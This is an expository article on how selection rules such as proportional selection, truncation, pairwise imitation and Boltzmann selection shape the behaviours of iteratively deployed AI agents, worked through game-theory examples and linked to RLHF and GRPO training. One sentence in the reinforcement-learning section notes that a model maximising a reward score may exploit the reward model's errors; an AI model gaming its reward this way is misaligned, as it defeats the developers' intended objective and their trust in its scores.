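# How selection rules shape the norms of repeatedly redeployed AI agents

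## Iterated deployment, norms and three ways of choosing which agents continue

Iterated deployment is a cycle in which people release AI agents, score their performance, and replace those they drop with new agents derived from those they keep. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, now usually built on a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text). The cycle can happen without anyone planning it as a whole, for example when a company retires a version that loses customers or a user switches to an assistant that a colleague recommends. After enough rounds, the remaining agents may commonly behave in ways that no developer chose.

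Which behaviours spread depends partly on the selection rule, the function that turns a set of scores into each agent's share of the next generation. Two firms could run the same agents on the same tasks and record the same scores, but end up with different populations because one keeps the better half and the other copies only the winner. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) re-ran political scientist Robert Axelrod's simulation of social norms under four selection rules. All four favoured high scorers, but the norm collapsed much more often under some rules than others.

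### The deployment cycle as an evolutionary process

Lewontin (1970) argues in *The Units of Selection* that a population evolves when its members differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. These conditions (variation, selection and inheritance) do not require genes. Writers disagree over whether the turnover of AI products should be called natural selection, but each condition has a concrete counterpart in AI.

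Variation among agents can be as slight as a difference in wording. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of twenty agents on a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave all twenty the same arithmetic problem each round. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an operator places before every task. In other set-ups the models also differ. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each of whom ran one of three models with either a "collective" or a "selfish" instruction.

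In the arithmetic market, a new agent could inherit only a prompt, because the agents had no memory. The experimenters had the model rewrite a successful agent's prompt "with variation" and gave the result to the newcomer. Willis and colleagues assumed a looser kind of copying, in which a user learns which model and attitude a more successful peer has chosen but never sees the strategy that the peer's assistant follows.

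One generation can also pass its behavior to the next through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) imitates a cycle in which people tend to publish a model's output when it is correct, and developers later train new models on text from the web. Corrêa and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3 4B, 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains, trained it further on the solutions that a checker accepted, and repeated the process. By the fifth generation, the number of solved puzzles had risen by 196% in two domains and by 401% in the third. The experiment had no explicit reward, but they proved that training only on accepted outputs is a special case of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a reward of one for accepted outputs and zero for the rest.

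Selection happens when poor performers are removed. In the arithmetic market, agents started with 1,000 units of currency, and any agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. Outside the laboratory, a user may switch assistants or a developer may withdraw a version. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, extend the idea to training. They propose studying reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings determine what a model learns to do more often, as cultural selection on AI.

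### When a common behaviour is a norm

A behaviour can spread through a population without becoming a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, a collective habit that does not depend on whether anyone expects others to do it. The entry also describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people conform to a social norm because they believe that others conform and that others think they ought to.

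Beliefs of that sort are hard to establish in a language model. Axelrod's test is easier to apply because it depends only on conduct. By this test, a norm is stronger the more regularly people follow a pattern of behaviour and the more often others punish those they catch departing from it. A slightly wider definition suits AI agents, since responses short of punishment can have the same effect. A norm is then a behaviour that is common in a population and that others usually uphold through their responses to those who depart from it.

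By this definition, the arithmetic market cannot produce norms. Its agents work alone and never learn what the others did, so if their answers grow longer or shorter, a habit has spread rather than a norm. Willis and colleagues' agents do affect one another, but each sees only how many agents cooperated in the previous round, not which ones. Norms can still form under those conditions, but an agent can penalise a defector only by withdrawing cooperation from the whole group, including the members who cooperated.

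### The games

Most research on selection and norms uses a few games in which each agent either cooperates or defects. *Truncation selection and diffusion on lattices* (Morsky and Bauch, 2017) obtains three of them from one payoff table by changing two entries. The table below uses numbers within that paper's ranges and adds the donor game. Each entry is the payoff to the agent named on the left.

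| | Prisoner's dilemma | Donor game | Hawk-dove | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates with a defector | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Defects against a defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma because each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two cooperators earn 1 each, while two defectors earn nothing.

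The donor game has the same structure, spread over separate encounters. One agent may pay a cost to give another a larger benefit. The table assumes a cost of 1, a benefit of 2, and one turn for each agent in each role. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a version of this game to model successive releases of AI models as generations. Reputation can sustain cooperation here. If agents help only those with a good record of helping, free riders do worse, provided that the benefit multiplied by the chance of knowing a partner's record exceeds the cost. With the payoffs above, agents must know that record more than half the time. Agents that help everybody can undermine this arrangement. They earn as much as the discriminating helpers when there are no free riders, and once they are common, free riders can return.

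Hawk-dove is a contest over a resource in which hawks (the defectors) fight and doves give way. Hawks do better than doves against doves but worse against hawks, so neither type can take over. With these payoffs, the two types earn the same when each makes up half of the population. In the stag hunt, the best reply is to do what the other player does, so the outcome depends on the starting population. With these payoffs, cooperation spreads if more than half of the population already cooperates and dies out if less than half does. Neither game is a social dilemma in the strict sense, because defecting is not always the better choice.

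The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each agent holds one unit and either keeps it or contributes it. The contributions grow by a factor k, and the group divides the total equally among all members, contributors or not. Willis and colleagues set k at 2, which in a group of four gives these payoffs:

| Other members who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
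| Payoff from keeping the unit | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

An agent always earns half a unit more by keeping its unit, but agents earn 2 units each if everyone in the group contributes and only 1 each if everyone keeps. The temptation to keep the unit grows with the size of the group. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back about 0.03 of the unit it gave up.

### The three selection rules

Under proportional selection, each agent's share of the next generation is proportional to its score. When some kinds of agent are already more common than others, the rule reads:

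new share = old share × score ÷ average score

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, compare it to a roulette wheel whose fields vary in size with fitness. The continuous-time counterpart for a very large population is the replicator equation, on which most of evolutionary game theory rests:

rate of change of a strategy's share = share × (its payoff − average payoff)

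Under this equation, the even mix of hawks and doves is an evolutionarily stable state, meaning the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

Roulette-wheel selection fails when scores are negative, because an agent's chance of being copied cannot be below zero. Modellers fix this in different ways, and their fixes also change how strongly the rule selects. Traulsen and Hauert describe a fitness of 1 − w + w × payoff, where w sets the selection strength, or how sharply differences in score become differences in survival or copying. They also mention an exponential version that works with any payoff. Galan and Izquierdo subtracted the lowest score in each generation from every score, which guarantees that the worst agent leaves no copies.

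Truncation selection removes the agents below a cut-off and lets the rest reproduce equally. If a fraction T of N agents survives, *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) gives each survivor a selection probability of 1/(TN) and every other agent zero. Zhang and Morsky (2024), in *Worst-case control via linear programming*, describe the principle as adequacy, meaning that an agent has to pass the cut-off but gains nothing by passing it by a wide margin.

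The threshold for selection can be a fixed share of the population or a fixed score. A fixed share always leaves survivors, but a fixed score can keep every agent or, if all fall short, none. The arithmetic market combined the two. Agents were removed if they fell below a fixed threshold, bankruptcy, and the five most profitable survivors were equally likely to be the parent of each replacement.

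Imitation of the successful covers cases in which agents, or the people who run them, copy others who have scored higher. At its most extreme everyone copies the single best performer, which, as Morsky and Bauch point out, is truncation selection with one survivor. A more gradual version is the pairwise imitation rule, also known as the Fermi rule after the function it borrows from physics. An agent compares itself with one other agent, picked at random, and copies it with probability

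p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × gap))

where the gap is the other agent's score minus its own and b is the selection strength. With b at zero the choice is a coin toss. As b grows, p approaches certainty for any better-scoring model and zero for any worse one, so that only the order of the scores matters. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* presents the rule for this reason as a single framework that runs from random drift to strict imitation. At moderate values an agent sometimes copies a worse performer. The rule also differs from the roulette wheel in what an agent's success is measured against: *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) stresses that it compares two payoffs directly and lets the agent decline to switch.

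The effect of a given value of b depends on the scale of the scores. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows that adding a constant to every payoff leaves the rule's behaviour unchanged, while multiplying every payoff by a factor multiplies the selection strength by the same factor. Willis and colleagues, for instance, set the strength at 1 and rescaled all scores to lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible gap is then 1, so a user with the worst possible score copies one with the best 73% of the time, and the reverse happens 27% of the time. If scores ran from 0 to 10, the same setting would make the user with the worst possible score nearly certain to copy the one with the best.

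### Four agents under each rule

Suppose four equally common kinds of agent score 10, 6, 5 and 3. The table shows the percentage of the next generation that descends from each kind, first with these scores, then with the top score raised to 100, and then with 100 added to every original score. The pairwise rows assume a large population in which every agent makes one comparison.

| Rule | 10, 6, 5, 3 | 100, 6, 5, 3 | 110, 106, 105, 103 |
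|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 42, 25, 21, 12.5 | 88, 5, 4, 3 | 26, 25, 25, 24 |
| Keep the top half | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 50, 50, 0, 0 |
| Keep scores above 5.5 | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| Keep scores at or above average | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 50, 50, 0, 0 |
| Copy the best | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 |
| Pairwise imitation, b = 1 | 43, 28, 21, 8 | 44, 27, 21, 8 | 43, 28, 21, 8 |
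| Pairwise imitation, b = 0.1 | 30, 25, 24, 21 | 44, 20, 19, 17 | 30, 25, 24, 21 |

Proportional selection responds to the margins between scores. If the top agent's lead becomes very large, that agent nearly takes over in one generation. Adding a hundred points to every score almost halts selection, because a four-point lead is then small relative to the totals. Both changes affect the pace of selection but not the agents' ranking. Keeping the top half and copying the best depend only on rank, so neither change affects them.

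Truncation depends only on rank when it keeps a fixed share of agents. The other two forms also depend on the scores themselves. With a fixed cut-off of 5.5, the runaway success has no effect on the other agents, but selection stops once everybody receives the bonus. With a cut-off at the average, one of the rules Galan and Izquierdo included, the bonus has no effect, but one exceptional score raises the average to 28.5 and eliminates the second-best agent, even though its own performance has not changed.

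Pairwise imitation ignores the bonus because its formula uses only gaps. Its response to the runaway success depends on the strength b. When b is 1, almost everyone who met the leader already copied it, so a bigger lead adds next to nothing. When b is 0.1, the leader's share climbs from 30% to 44%. The share can't go higher in one round because only a quarter of the agents compare themselves with that leader.

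### What else decides which agents continue

The selection rule is one part of a selection regime, the whole arrangement that decides which agents continue. The regime also includes the score, the comparison group and the source of new variants, each of which can produce an effect that the rule appears to have caused.

The score determines what counts as success. Pilgrim and colleagues ran their market under two payment schemes, one that fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and one that charged a unit for every token (a short chunk of text) they produced. Both schemes used the same procedures for removing and copying agents. However, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the score. An average of 0.74 agents went bankrupt per round under the fine and 1.99 under the charge, so changing the score also changed how quickly the population turned over. A test of the selection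 rule has to hold the scores fixed, as in the table above, and vary only how they are used to choose which agents continue.

Which agents continue also depends on who competes with whom. If all four agents compete in one pool and the top half survives, the agents with 10 and 6 continue. If the agent with 10 competes only with the agent with 6, and the agent with 5 only with the agent with 3, the survivors are those with 10 and 5. If the agents with 10 and 3 form a team and the judges keep the better team, that pair wins by 13 to 11, and the agent with 3 survives despite having the lowest score. This last change moves the level of selection from individual agents to groups.

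In a social dilemma, the choice of which agents or groups to compare can determine whether selection favours cooperation. In the public goods game with groups of four, if three members contribute, each contributor earns 1.5 and the defector earns 2.5. If only one contributes, it earns 0.5 and each defector earns 1.5. Defectors earn more than contributors in both groups, so ranking agents within each group favours defection. Ranking whole groups favours cooperation, because the group with three contributors earns 7 in total and the other earns 5.

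Finally, new variants may lean in one direction before any selection takes place, which is called mutation bias. To look for it, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral version of their market in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen prompts. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds. With ten runs, the change was not statistically significant, but they could not rule out that the rewriting step itself tended to produce prompts that led to longer and more careful working. In the market that fined errors, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%, and the neutral runs show why selection may not explain all of that rise.

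The supply of variants also limits what any selection rule can do. As Traulsen and Hauert note, a strategy that dies out under the replicator equation never reappears, and the same holds for any rule that only copies existing strategies. Truncation that keeps the top half removes two of the four kinds of agent in a single generation, while proportional selection keeps all four and only shrinks the shares of the two weakest. If the third agent's behaviour would have done well later against a different mix of opponents, under truncation it can't return until someone invents it again.

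## Mathematical results: the same game under different selection rules

The four agents compared earlier had fixed scores. In a game, scores depend on the mix of opponents, which changes with each generation of selection. Two selection rules that agree on which type scores higher can therefore produce different populations. Hawk-dove is the simplest game in which this happens.

### From proportional selection to the replicator equation

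The replicator equation is proportional selection in very small steps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, start from a population in which an agent with payoff u adds δ × u offspring during a time step of length δ. If a strategy has share x, and the average payoff in the population is ū, then after one step:

new share = x × (1 + δu) ÷ (1 + δū)

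Subtracting the old share gives the change:

change in share = δ × x × (u − ū) ÷ (1 + δū)

Dividing by δ gives the rate of change. As the steps get shorter, the term 1 + δū approaches 1 and the rate approaches x × (u − ū), which is the replicator equation.

The term in the denominator still matters when the steps are long. It is why adding a hundred points to every score nearly stopped proportional selection in the earlier example, and it also steadies the process. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove that in a simplified hawk-dove game, proportional selection takes any mixed population to the stable mix, however long the steps are.

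### Copying in proportion to the gap

Imitation can lead to the same equation. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, considers people who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs. Between choices, each person sees what one other person did and earned, and nobody remembers earlier rounds. Schlag looked for copying rules that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the actions turn out to be worth. Such rules only ever switch to an action that the person has just observed, and the net tendency to switch must be proportional to the payoff gap. The best of them never copies a worse performer, and copies a better one with probability

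(other's payoff − own payoff) ÷ (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff)

Copying anyone who did better favours actions that win often, even when another action has a higher average payoff. Suppose a safe action always yields 3, while a gamble yields 10 with a probability of 40% and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 4 on average, but it loses 60% of its comparisons with the safe action, so a large population that copies every better performer ends up choosing the safe action. Under Schlag's rule, a person who sees the gamble win copies it 70% of the time, because the gap is 7 out of a possible 10. A person whose gamble has failed switches to the safe action only 30% of the time, because the gap is 3. The gamble therefore gains 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 per comparison and loses 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so it spreads.

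To find what this rule does to a population, count the switches. A strategy with share x gains followers from each worse strategy in proportion to x, to the other strategy's share and to the payoff gap between them. It loses followers to better strategies in the same way. The sum of these gains and losses is

change in share = x × (payoff − average payoff) ÷ (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff)

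This is the replicator equation with a step length of one divided by the payoff range. Schlag proved that it closely approximates how a large population changes over a limited number of rounds. *Which one should I imitate?* extends the model to people who observe two others. In that case, a variant of the same rule is best, and the population follows a related equation.

### Hawks and doves under seven rules

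Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, compared proportional selection with several rules that programmers commonly use. The paper extends one that they published in 2000. Its subject is coevolutionary algorithms, which are computer searches in which the candidates earn their scores by playing one another. The group's hawk-dove game has these payoffs:

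| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −25 | 50 |
| Dove | 0 | 15 |

If a fraction h of the population are hawks and everyone plays everyone, a hawk earns 50 − 75h on average and a dove earns 15 − 15h. Both earn 6.25 when h is 7/12, or about 58.3%. Hawks earn more than doves when h is lower, and doves earn more when it is higher. Proportional selection needs positive scores, so the game adds 26 to every payoff.

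In a population with 55% hawks, a hawk scores 8.75 + 26 = 34.75, a dove scores 6.75 + 26 = 32.75, and the average is 33.85. Under proportional selection, the next generation has 0.55 × 34.75 ÷ 33.85 = 56.5% hawks. If the rule instead replaces the worse half of the population with copies of the better half, the next generation is all hawks, because hawks score higher than doves and are numerous enough to fill the better half.

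The table shows what happens to the same starting population under these and other rules. The truncation and ranking formulas come from Ficici and colleagues' analysis, as reprinted in *Complex Co-Evolutionary Dynamics* (Tiňo, Chong and Yao, 2012).

| Rule | Hawks after one generation | After two | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional selection, 26 added | 56.5% | 57.3% | Settles at 58.3% |
| Schlag's imitation rule | 55.7% | 56.2% | Settles at 58.3% |
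| Boltzmann selection, b = 0.1 | 59.9% | 57.6% | Settles at 58.3% |
| Boltzmann selection, b = 1 | 90% | Almost none | Swings between extremes |
| Linear ranking | 71% | 55% | Alternates between 71% and 55% |
| Worst 10% replaced by copies of best 10% | 65% | 55% | Alternates between 65% and 55% |
| Worst 38% replaced by copies of best 38% | 93% | 86% | Never settles |
| Worst half replaced by copies of best half | 100% | 100% | All hawks |
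| Best 10% replace everyone | 100% | 100% | All hawks |

Linear ranking gives each member of the better-scoring type twice as many offspring as each member of the other, however small the difference in score. When the population starts at 55% hawks, the hawks' advantage carries it far past the stable mix. Doves then score better, and the same two-to-one advantage returns the population to exactly 55% hawks.

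The outcome of truncation depends on how much of the population it replaces. With these payoffs, replacing more than 5/12 of the agents can produce an all-hawk population, whereas replacing a third or less allows regular cycles. Between those two values the population is chaotic, so small differences in the starting point grow until the outcome can't be predicted. With 38% replaced, populations that start with 55% and 56% hawks are 4 percentage points apart after three generations. After seven, one has 28% hawks and the other 60%.

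The harsher version of truncation, in which the best agents replace everyone, can end with all hawks or all doves. If the best 10% are the parents of the whole next generation, starting with 55% hawks leads to all hawks, but starting with 60% leads to all doves, because doves are then ahead and fill the top tenth. The average payoff is −25 among hawks only and 15 among doves only, compared with 6.25 at the stable mix. In this example, a difference of five percentage points at the start therefore determines whether the population ends up much worse off or better off than it would have been at the stable mix.

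Ficici and colleagues report that, apart from Boltzmann selection, every alternative to proportional selection that they tested fails to reach a stable mix of this kind at any setting. That is correct, but mild truncation comes close. If truncation replaces only 1% of the agents each generation, the share of hawks climbs to the stable mix and then alternates within one percentage point of it. Even when the share cycles between 55% and 65%, the average payoff is 5.25, only one point below that of the stable mix.

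When selection uses a fixed score threshold, Zhang and Morsky show that some thresholds allow every type to survive, while others drive at least one type to extinction and can wipe out the whole population. In the population with 55% hawks, hawks earn 8.75 and doves 6.75 before any bonus. A threshold of 5 removes nobody, so the mix stays at 55% hawks even though hawks score higher. A threshold of 8 removes the doves. The remaining hawks then meet only each other, earn −25 and also fall below the threshold.

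### Why rank rules overshoot

At 58% hawks, a hawk earns only 0.2 more than a dove. Under proportional selection, that small lead produces a small increase in hawks, and both shrink as the population approaches the stable mix. A rule based only on rank gives hawks the same advantage for a lead of 0.2 as for a lead of 20. The population moves a full step and overshoots the stable mix. Doves then earn more than hawks, so the next full step is back toward doves.

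This problem cannot arise if each type's score is fixed. The higher-scoring type then stays ahead however common it becomes, so every rule that favours higher scores moves the population towards consisting only of that type. The rules differ only in how fast they do this. Traulsen and Hauert call this case constant selection, and the arithmetic market described earlier came close to it.

Scores that depend on the other agents are necessary for overshooting but not enough to cause it. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors do better than cooperators in every mix, so truncation, ranking and proportional selection all lead to universal defection in a large, well-mixed population. In the stag hunt, the more successful type's lead grows as that type spreads, so all three rules take a given starting population to the same outcome. Among games with two types, the rules lead to different long-run outcomes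 only in those with the hawk-dove pattern, where each type does better when it is rare. Games with more types offer more ways for the order of the types' scores to change, and placing agents on a grid, where each meets only its neighbours, can make the rule matter even in the prisoner's dilemma.

Some AI training uses scores that depend on competitors. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) replaces the usual fixed reward model (a program trained to predict people's ratings) with a language model's win rate against other models, and chooses opponents using a chess-style rating system. The hawk-dove pattern would also require a style of answer that wins while rare and loses once common. An aggressive negotiating style might fit, since it could do badly against copies of itself, but a more accurate answer to a factual question would not.

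### Boltzmann selection

Boltzmann selection is the exponential version of proportional selection. It multiplies each type's share by an exponential function of its score and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one:

new share = old share × exp(b × score) ÷ total

Here b is the selection strength. A constant added to every score cancels out, so the rule works with negative payoffs without a bonus. Unlike a rank rule, it responds to the size of the gap between scores, but if b is large, even a small gap has a large effect.

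Whether the population settles depends on the selection strength, b. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos study the same formula as a learning algorithm called exponential weights. Their theorem implies that in the hawk-dove game above, Boltzmann selection reaches the stable mix if b is at most about 0.137. Above that value, each correction is larger than the error it corrects, and they prove that the population becomes chaotic at sufficiently high strengths. Ficici and colleagues also found convergence under weak selection and cycles or chaos under strong selection. In the hawk-dove game at b = 1, the population goes from 55% hawks to 90%, and then to about one hawk in 20 million agents, by which point a real population would have lost its hawks.

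The pairwise imitation rule has a similar limit. If every agent makes one comparison of average payoffs per generation, the stable mix in this game holds as long as b is below about 0.27. At very high strengths, the rule is equivalent to a tournament between two random agents, and one round raises the share of hawks from 55% to 80%.

In this game, copying in proportion to the gap becomes unstable when the step is longer than 0.137, according to Falniowski and Mertikopoulos's theorem. Schlag's step is well below that limit, at 0.013 (one divided by the payoff range of 75). Longer steps mean that agents revise their behaviour many times before anyone updates the scores. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski, 2024) proves that, for imitation rules in general, long enough steps make chaos unavoidable in games of the hawk-dove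 kind if the gain from being a rare hawk is close to the gain from being a rare dove.

### The link to reinforcement learning

Boltzmann selection also describes the target of a common way of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, maximising that score alone may lead the model to exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is often the model as it was before this stage of training:

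objective = average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective. This requires the quantity

reward − β × log(new probability ÷ old probability)

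to be the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ total

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as updating a prior belief with evidence. It is also one generation of Boltzmann selection on a population of possible answers, with selection strength 1/β. Suppose a model gives one kind of answer 55% of the time, and the reward model scores that kind two points above the alternative. The optimal share of that kind is 60% if β is 10 and 90% if β is 1. Without a penalty it is 100%, as under the rule of copying the best. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse onto the top-scoring answer would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

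They also consider yes-or-no preferences. For these, the target removes the unacceptable outputs and keeps the rest in their original proportions, which is truncation with a fixed cut-off. Corrêa and colleagues' planning experiment, described earlier, used this rule.

The penalty limits each round of training but not the total change over many rounds. If a developer uses each released model as the starting point for the next and keeps the reward and β the same, the exponents add. Ten rounds at β = 10 have the same optimum as one round at β = 1, so the 55% in the example becomes 90%. Because the reward is fixed, the population of answers moves steadily towards the highest-scoring kind without overshooting. Instability like that in hawk-dove would require a reward that changes with what the model or its competitors do.

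The formula describes where training aims, and actual training may fall short of it. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the target exactly, and that their account does not explain some regularities in how reward grows during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) looks at the path instead. Its subject is a model trained with GRPO, an algorithm that reinforces an answer according to how its reward compares with those of other answers in the same group. For a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of answers, the report gives this approximation:

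rate of change of log-odds = constant × g × π × (1 − π)

The log-odds are the logarithm of π ÷ (1 − π), and g is the behaviour's lead in reward, measured in standard deviations within the group. Behaviours spread when g is positive, become rarer when it is negative, and stay about as common as they were before reinforcement learning when it is near zero. The developers fitted the constant to a single training run and reused it for others. They found that starting prevalence and selective advantage together predicted the changes better than prevalence alone.

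The equation resembles the replicator equation but differs for rare behaviours. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds of two types change at a rate equal to the payoff gap, whatever their shares. Under the Beam equation, the log-odds of a behaviour found in 1% of answers change about 25 times more slowly than those of one found in half of them, given the same g. Measuring the lead in standard deviations also makes the method more like a rank rule. If nothing else affects the rewards within a group, a lead of a hundredth of a point has the same effect as a lead of ten points.

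### The dispute over finite populations

The results for hawk-dove assume an infinite population, in which shares can take any value and chance plays no part. In papers published between 1995 and 1998, David Fogel and colleagues questioned whether such results apply to real populations. They simulated the same hawk-dove game with 60, 600 and 6,000 agents, starting at the stable mix of 7/12 hawks, and had every agent play every other. Each generation, copies of the better half replaced the worse half. The populations always left the stable mix. With noisy payoffs, the two smaller populations fluctuated in an apparently chaotic way or went through short-lived cycles, and the largest ended up as all hawks. Without noise or mutation, the population immediately became all hawks. Fogel and colleagues concluded that evolutionary game theory loses its predictive power in finite populations.

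Ficici and Pollack, in *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies*, replied that the selection rule was the cause. Whenever hawks make up at least half of the population but less than 7/12, they fill the entire higher-scoring half, so truncation produces all hawks even in an infinite population. At exactly 7/12, the two types score equally, and the result depends on how the program breaks ties. The simulations had changed both the population size and the selection rule that the theory assumes, so they could not show which change mattered.

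Fogel and colleagues had also run simulations with roulette-wheel selection, the random form of proportional selection, and found smaller but statistically significant departures from 7/12. Ficici and Pollack traced part of the difference to the benchmark, which assumes an infinite population. In a finite population, an agent does not play against itself, so a hawk meets slightly fewer hawks than the benchmark assumes. With 60 agents, the two types earn the same when 59.4% are hawks, rather than 58.3% (7/12).

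To isolate the effect of chance, Ficici and Pollack let agents play themselves and ran the roulette wheel for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each of five population sizes. The average share of hawks was 57.8% with 60 agents and 58.3% with 900. Every average was slightly but significantly below 7/12, because a population with too few hawks takes longer to recover than one with too many, so random dips last longer than random peaks. A calculation that included this asymmetry predicted the averages closely. They then replaced the repeated spins with a single spin of a wheel with equally spaced pointers, one for each agent. This method gives each agent its proportional number of offspring, rounded up or down. With 100 agents, the average no longer differed significantly from 7/12.

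Ficici and Pollack had the stronger case on the main point, since proportional selection stayed within about half a percentage point of the theory with only 60 agents. But finite populations still differ fundamentally from infinite ones, because under the roulette wheel one type can always leave no offspring by chance, and without new variants it can never return. Every finite population therefore eventually becomes all hawks or all doves. Traulsen and Hauert add that in games with a stable mix, the average time until this happens grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population the mix can last far longer than anyone would observe it.

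Tiňo and colleagues later raised a different objection to the simulations of infinite populations under truncation and other rank rules. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a simulated population's path differs slightly from the true one at each step. In some chaotic systems this is harmless because a true path always runs close to the computed one. They proved that truncation, ranking and tournament selection lack this property in games with a stable mix. A population exactly at the mix stays there, but one that differs from it even slightly jumps away. A rounding error can therefore put a computed population on the stable mix and a later error can move it off, which no true path could do. The same argument applies to a large finite population, whose shares also differ slightly from the infinite model's.

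This objection weakens claims about the detailed course of chaotic populations over many generations, but it does not show that the rank rules settle at the stable mix. The proof depends on the jump at that mix, which also stops the rules from settling there. Anyone can check the cycles and the sudden shift to all hawks by hand.

### New variants and noise

Under truncation, an all-hawk population stays that way only because no doves remain to copy. A single dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −25, so it ranks first. Suppose 1% of an all-hawk population turn into doves, and truncation again replaces the worse half each generation. The doves double each generation until they make up 64% of the population, at which point hawks do better again. The share of hawks then goes to 72%, 44%, 88%, 76% and 52%, and in the twelfth generation the population is back to all hawks. If new variants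 kept appearing, truncation would produce repeated large swings rather than a permanent all-hawk population. Under proportional selection, the same few doves would multiply until the population reached the stable mix, and later mutants would barely disturb it.

Agents can also introduce new strategies by working them out themselves instead of copying, a process Traulsen and Hauert call innovative. Innovation prevents strategies from being lost permanently, but it does not guarantee stability. Bielawski and colleagues prove that for every hawk-dove-type game, some innovative rules lead to chaos when the steps are long. They also cite earlier results showing that, even in continuous time, innovation can preserve strategies that do worse than another strategy in every situation, whereas imitation eliminates them.

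Noise in the scores makes truncation less severe, because luck puts some members of the weaker type in the better half. In Fogel and colleagues' noisy simulations, two fighting hawks received 50 and −100 instead of −25 each, and two doves received 40 and −10 instead of 15 each. Ficici and Pollack suspect that the population of 6,000 still became all hawks because each agent played so many games that its luck averaged out. If so, more thorough testing would make truncation more likely to eliminate a type, since the ranking would reflect even a slight difference in average payoff. Luck does not average out across copies of an agent when they all share it. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a lineage whose copies all take the same action dies out the first time that action goes unrewarded.

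## Mathematical results: noisy scores, risk-taking and harm to rivals

An agent's score in any one round depends partly on luck, and some agents' scores vary more than others'. Two trading agents might earn the same average profit, one through small, steady gains and the other through a mix of large gains and large losses. The selection rule determines which of them spreads. Under truncation, the result depends on where the cut-off falls.

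### Where the cut-off falls

Suppose a large population is half safe agents and half risky ones. Their scores are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with a mean of 0 for both kinds and a standard deviation of 1 for safe agents and 2 for risky ones. A rule that keeps the top 10% has a cut-off of about 1.9. Only 2.9% of safe agents score that high, compared with 17.1% of risky agents, so about 86% of the survivors are risky. A rule that removes the bottom 10% has a cut-off of about −1.9. It removes 17.1% of the risky agents and 2.9% of the safe ones, so about 46% of the survivors are risky.

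| Rule | Risky agents in the next generation | Average score at which safe agents would hold their share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 1% | 99.9% | 2.33 |
| Keep the top 10% | 86% | 1.28 |
| Keep the top 25% | 64% | 0.67 |
| Keep the top half | 50% | 0 |
| Remove the bottom 25% | 45% | −0.67 |
| Remove the bottom 10% | 46% | −1.28 |

The last column shows how much average performance can be lost by using a cut-off. If safe agents averaged 1.28 instead of 0, exactly 10% of each kind would score above 2.56, and a rule that kept the top 10% would leave the mix unchanged. With any smaller lead, the safe agents' share would shrink even though they scored higher on average. When the rule removes only the bottom 10%, safe agents can average 1.28 less than the others and still keep their share.

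Breeders have a formula for this effect, because some genes change how variable a trait is as well as its average. In *Effects on phenotypic variability of directional selection arising through genetic differences*, the advantage of a gene under truncation is

i × (effect on the mean ÷ σ) + ½ × i × x × (effect on the variance ÷ σ²)

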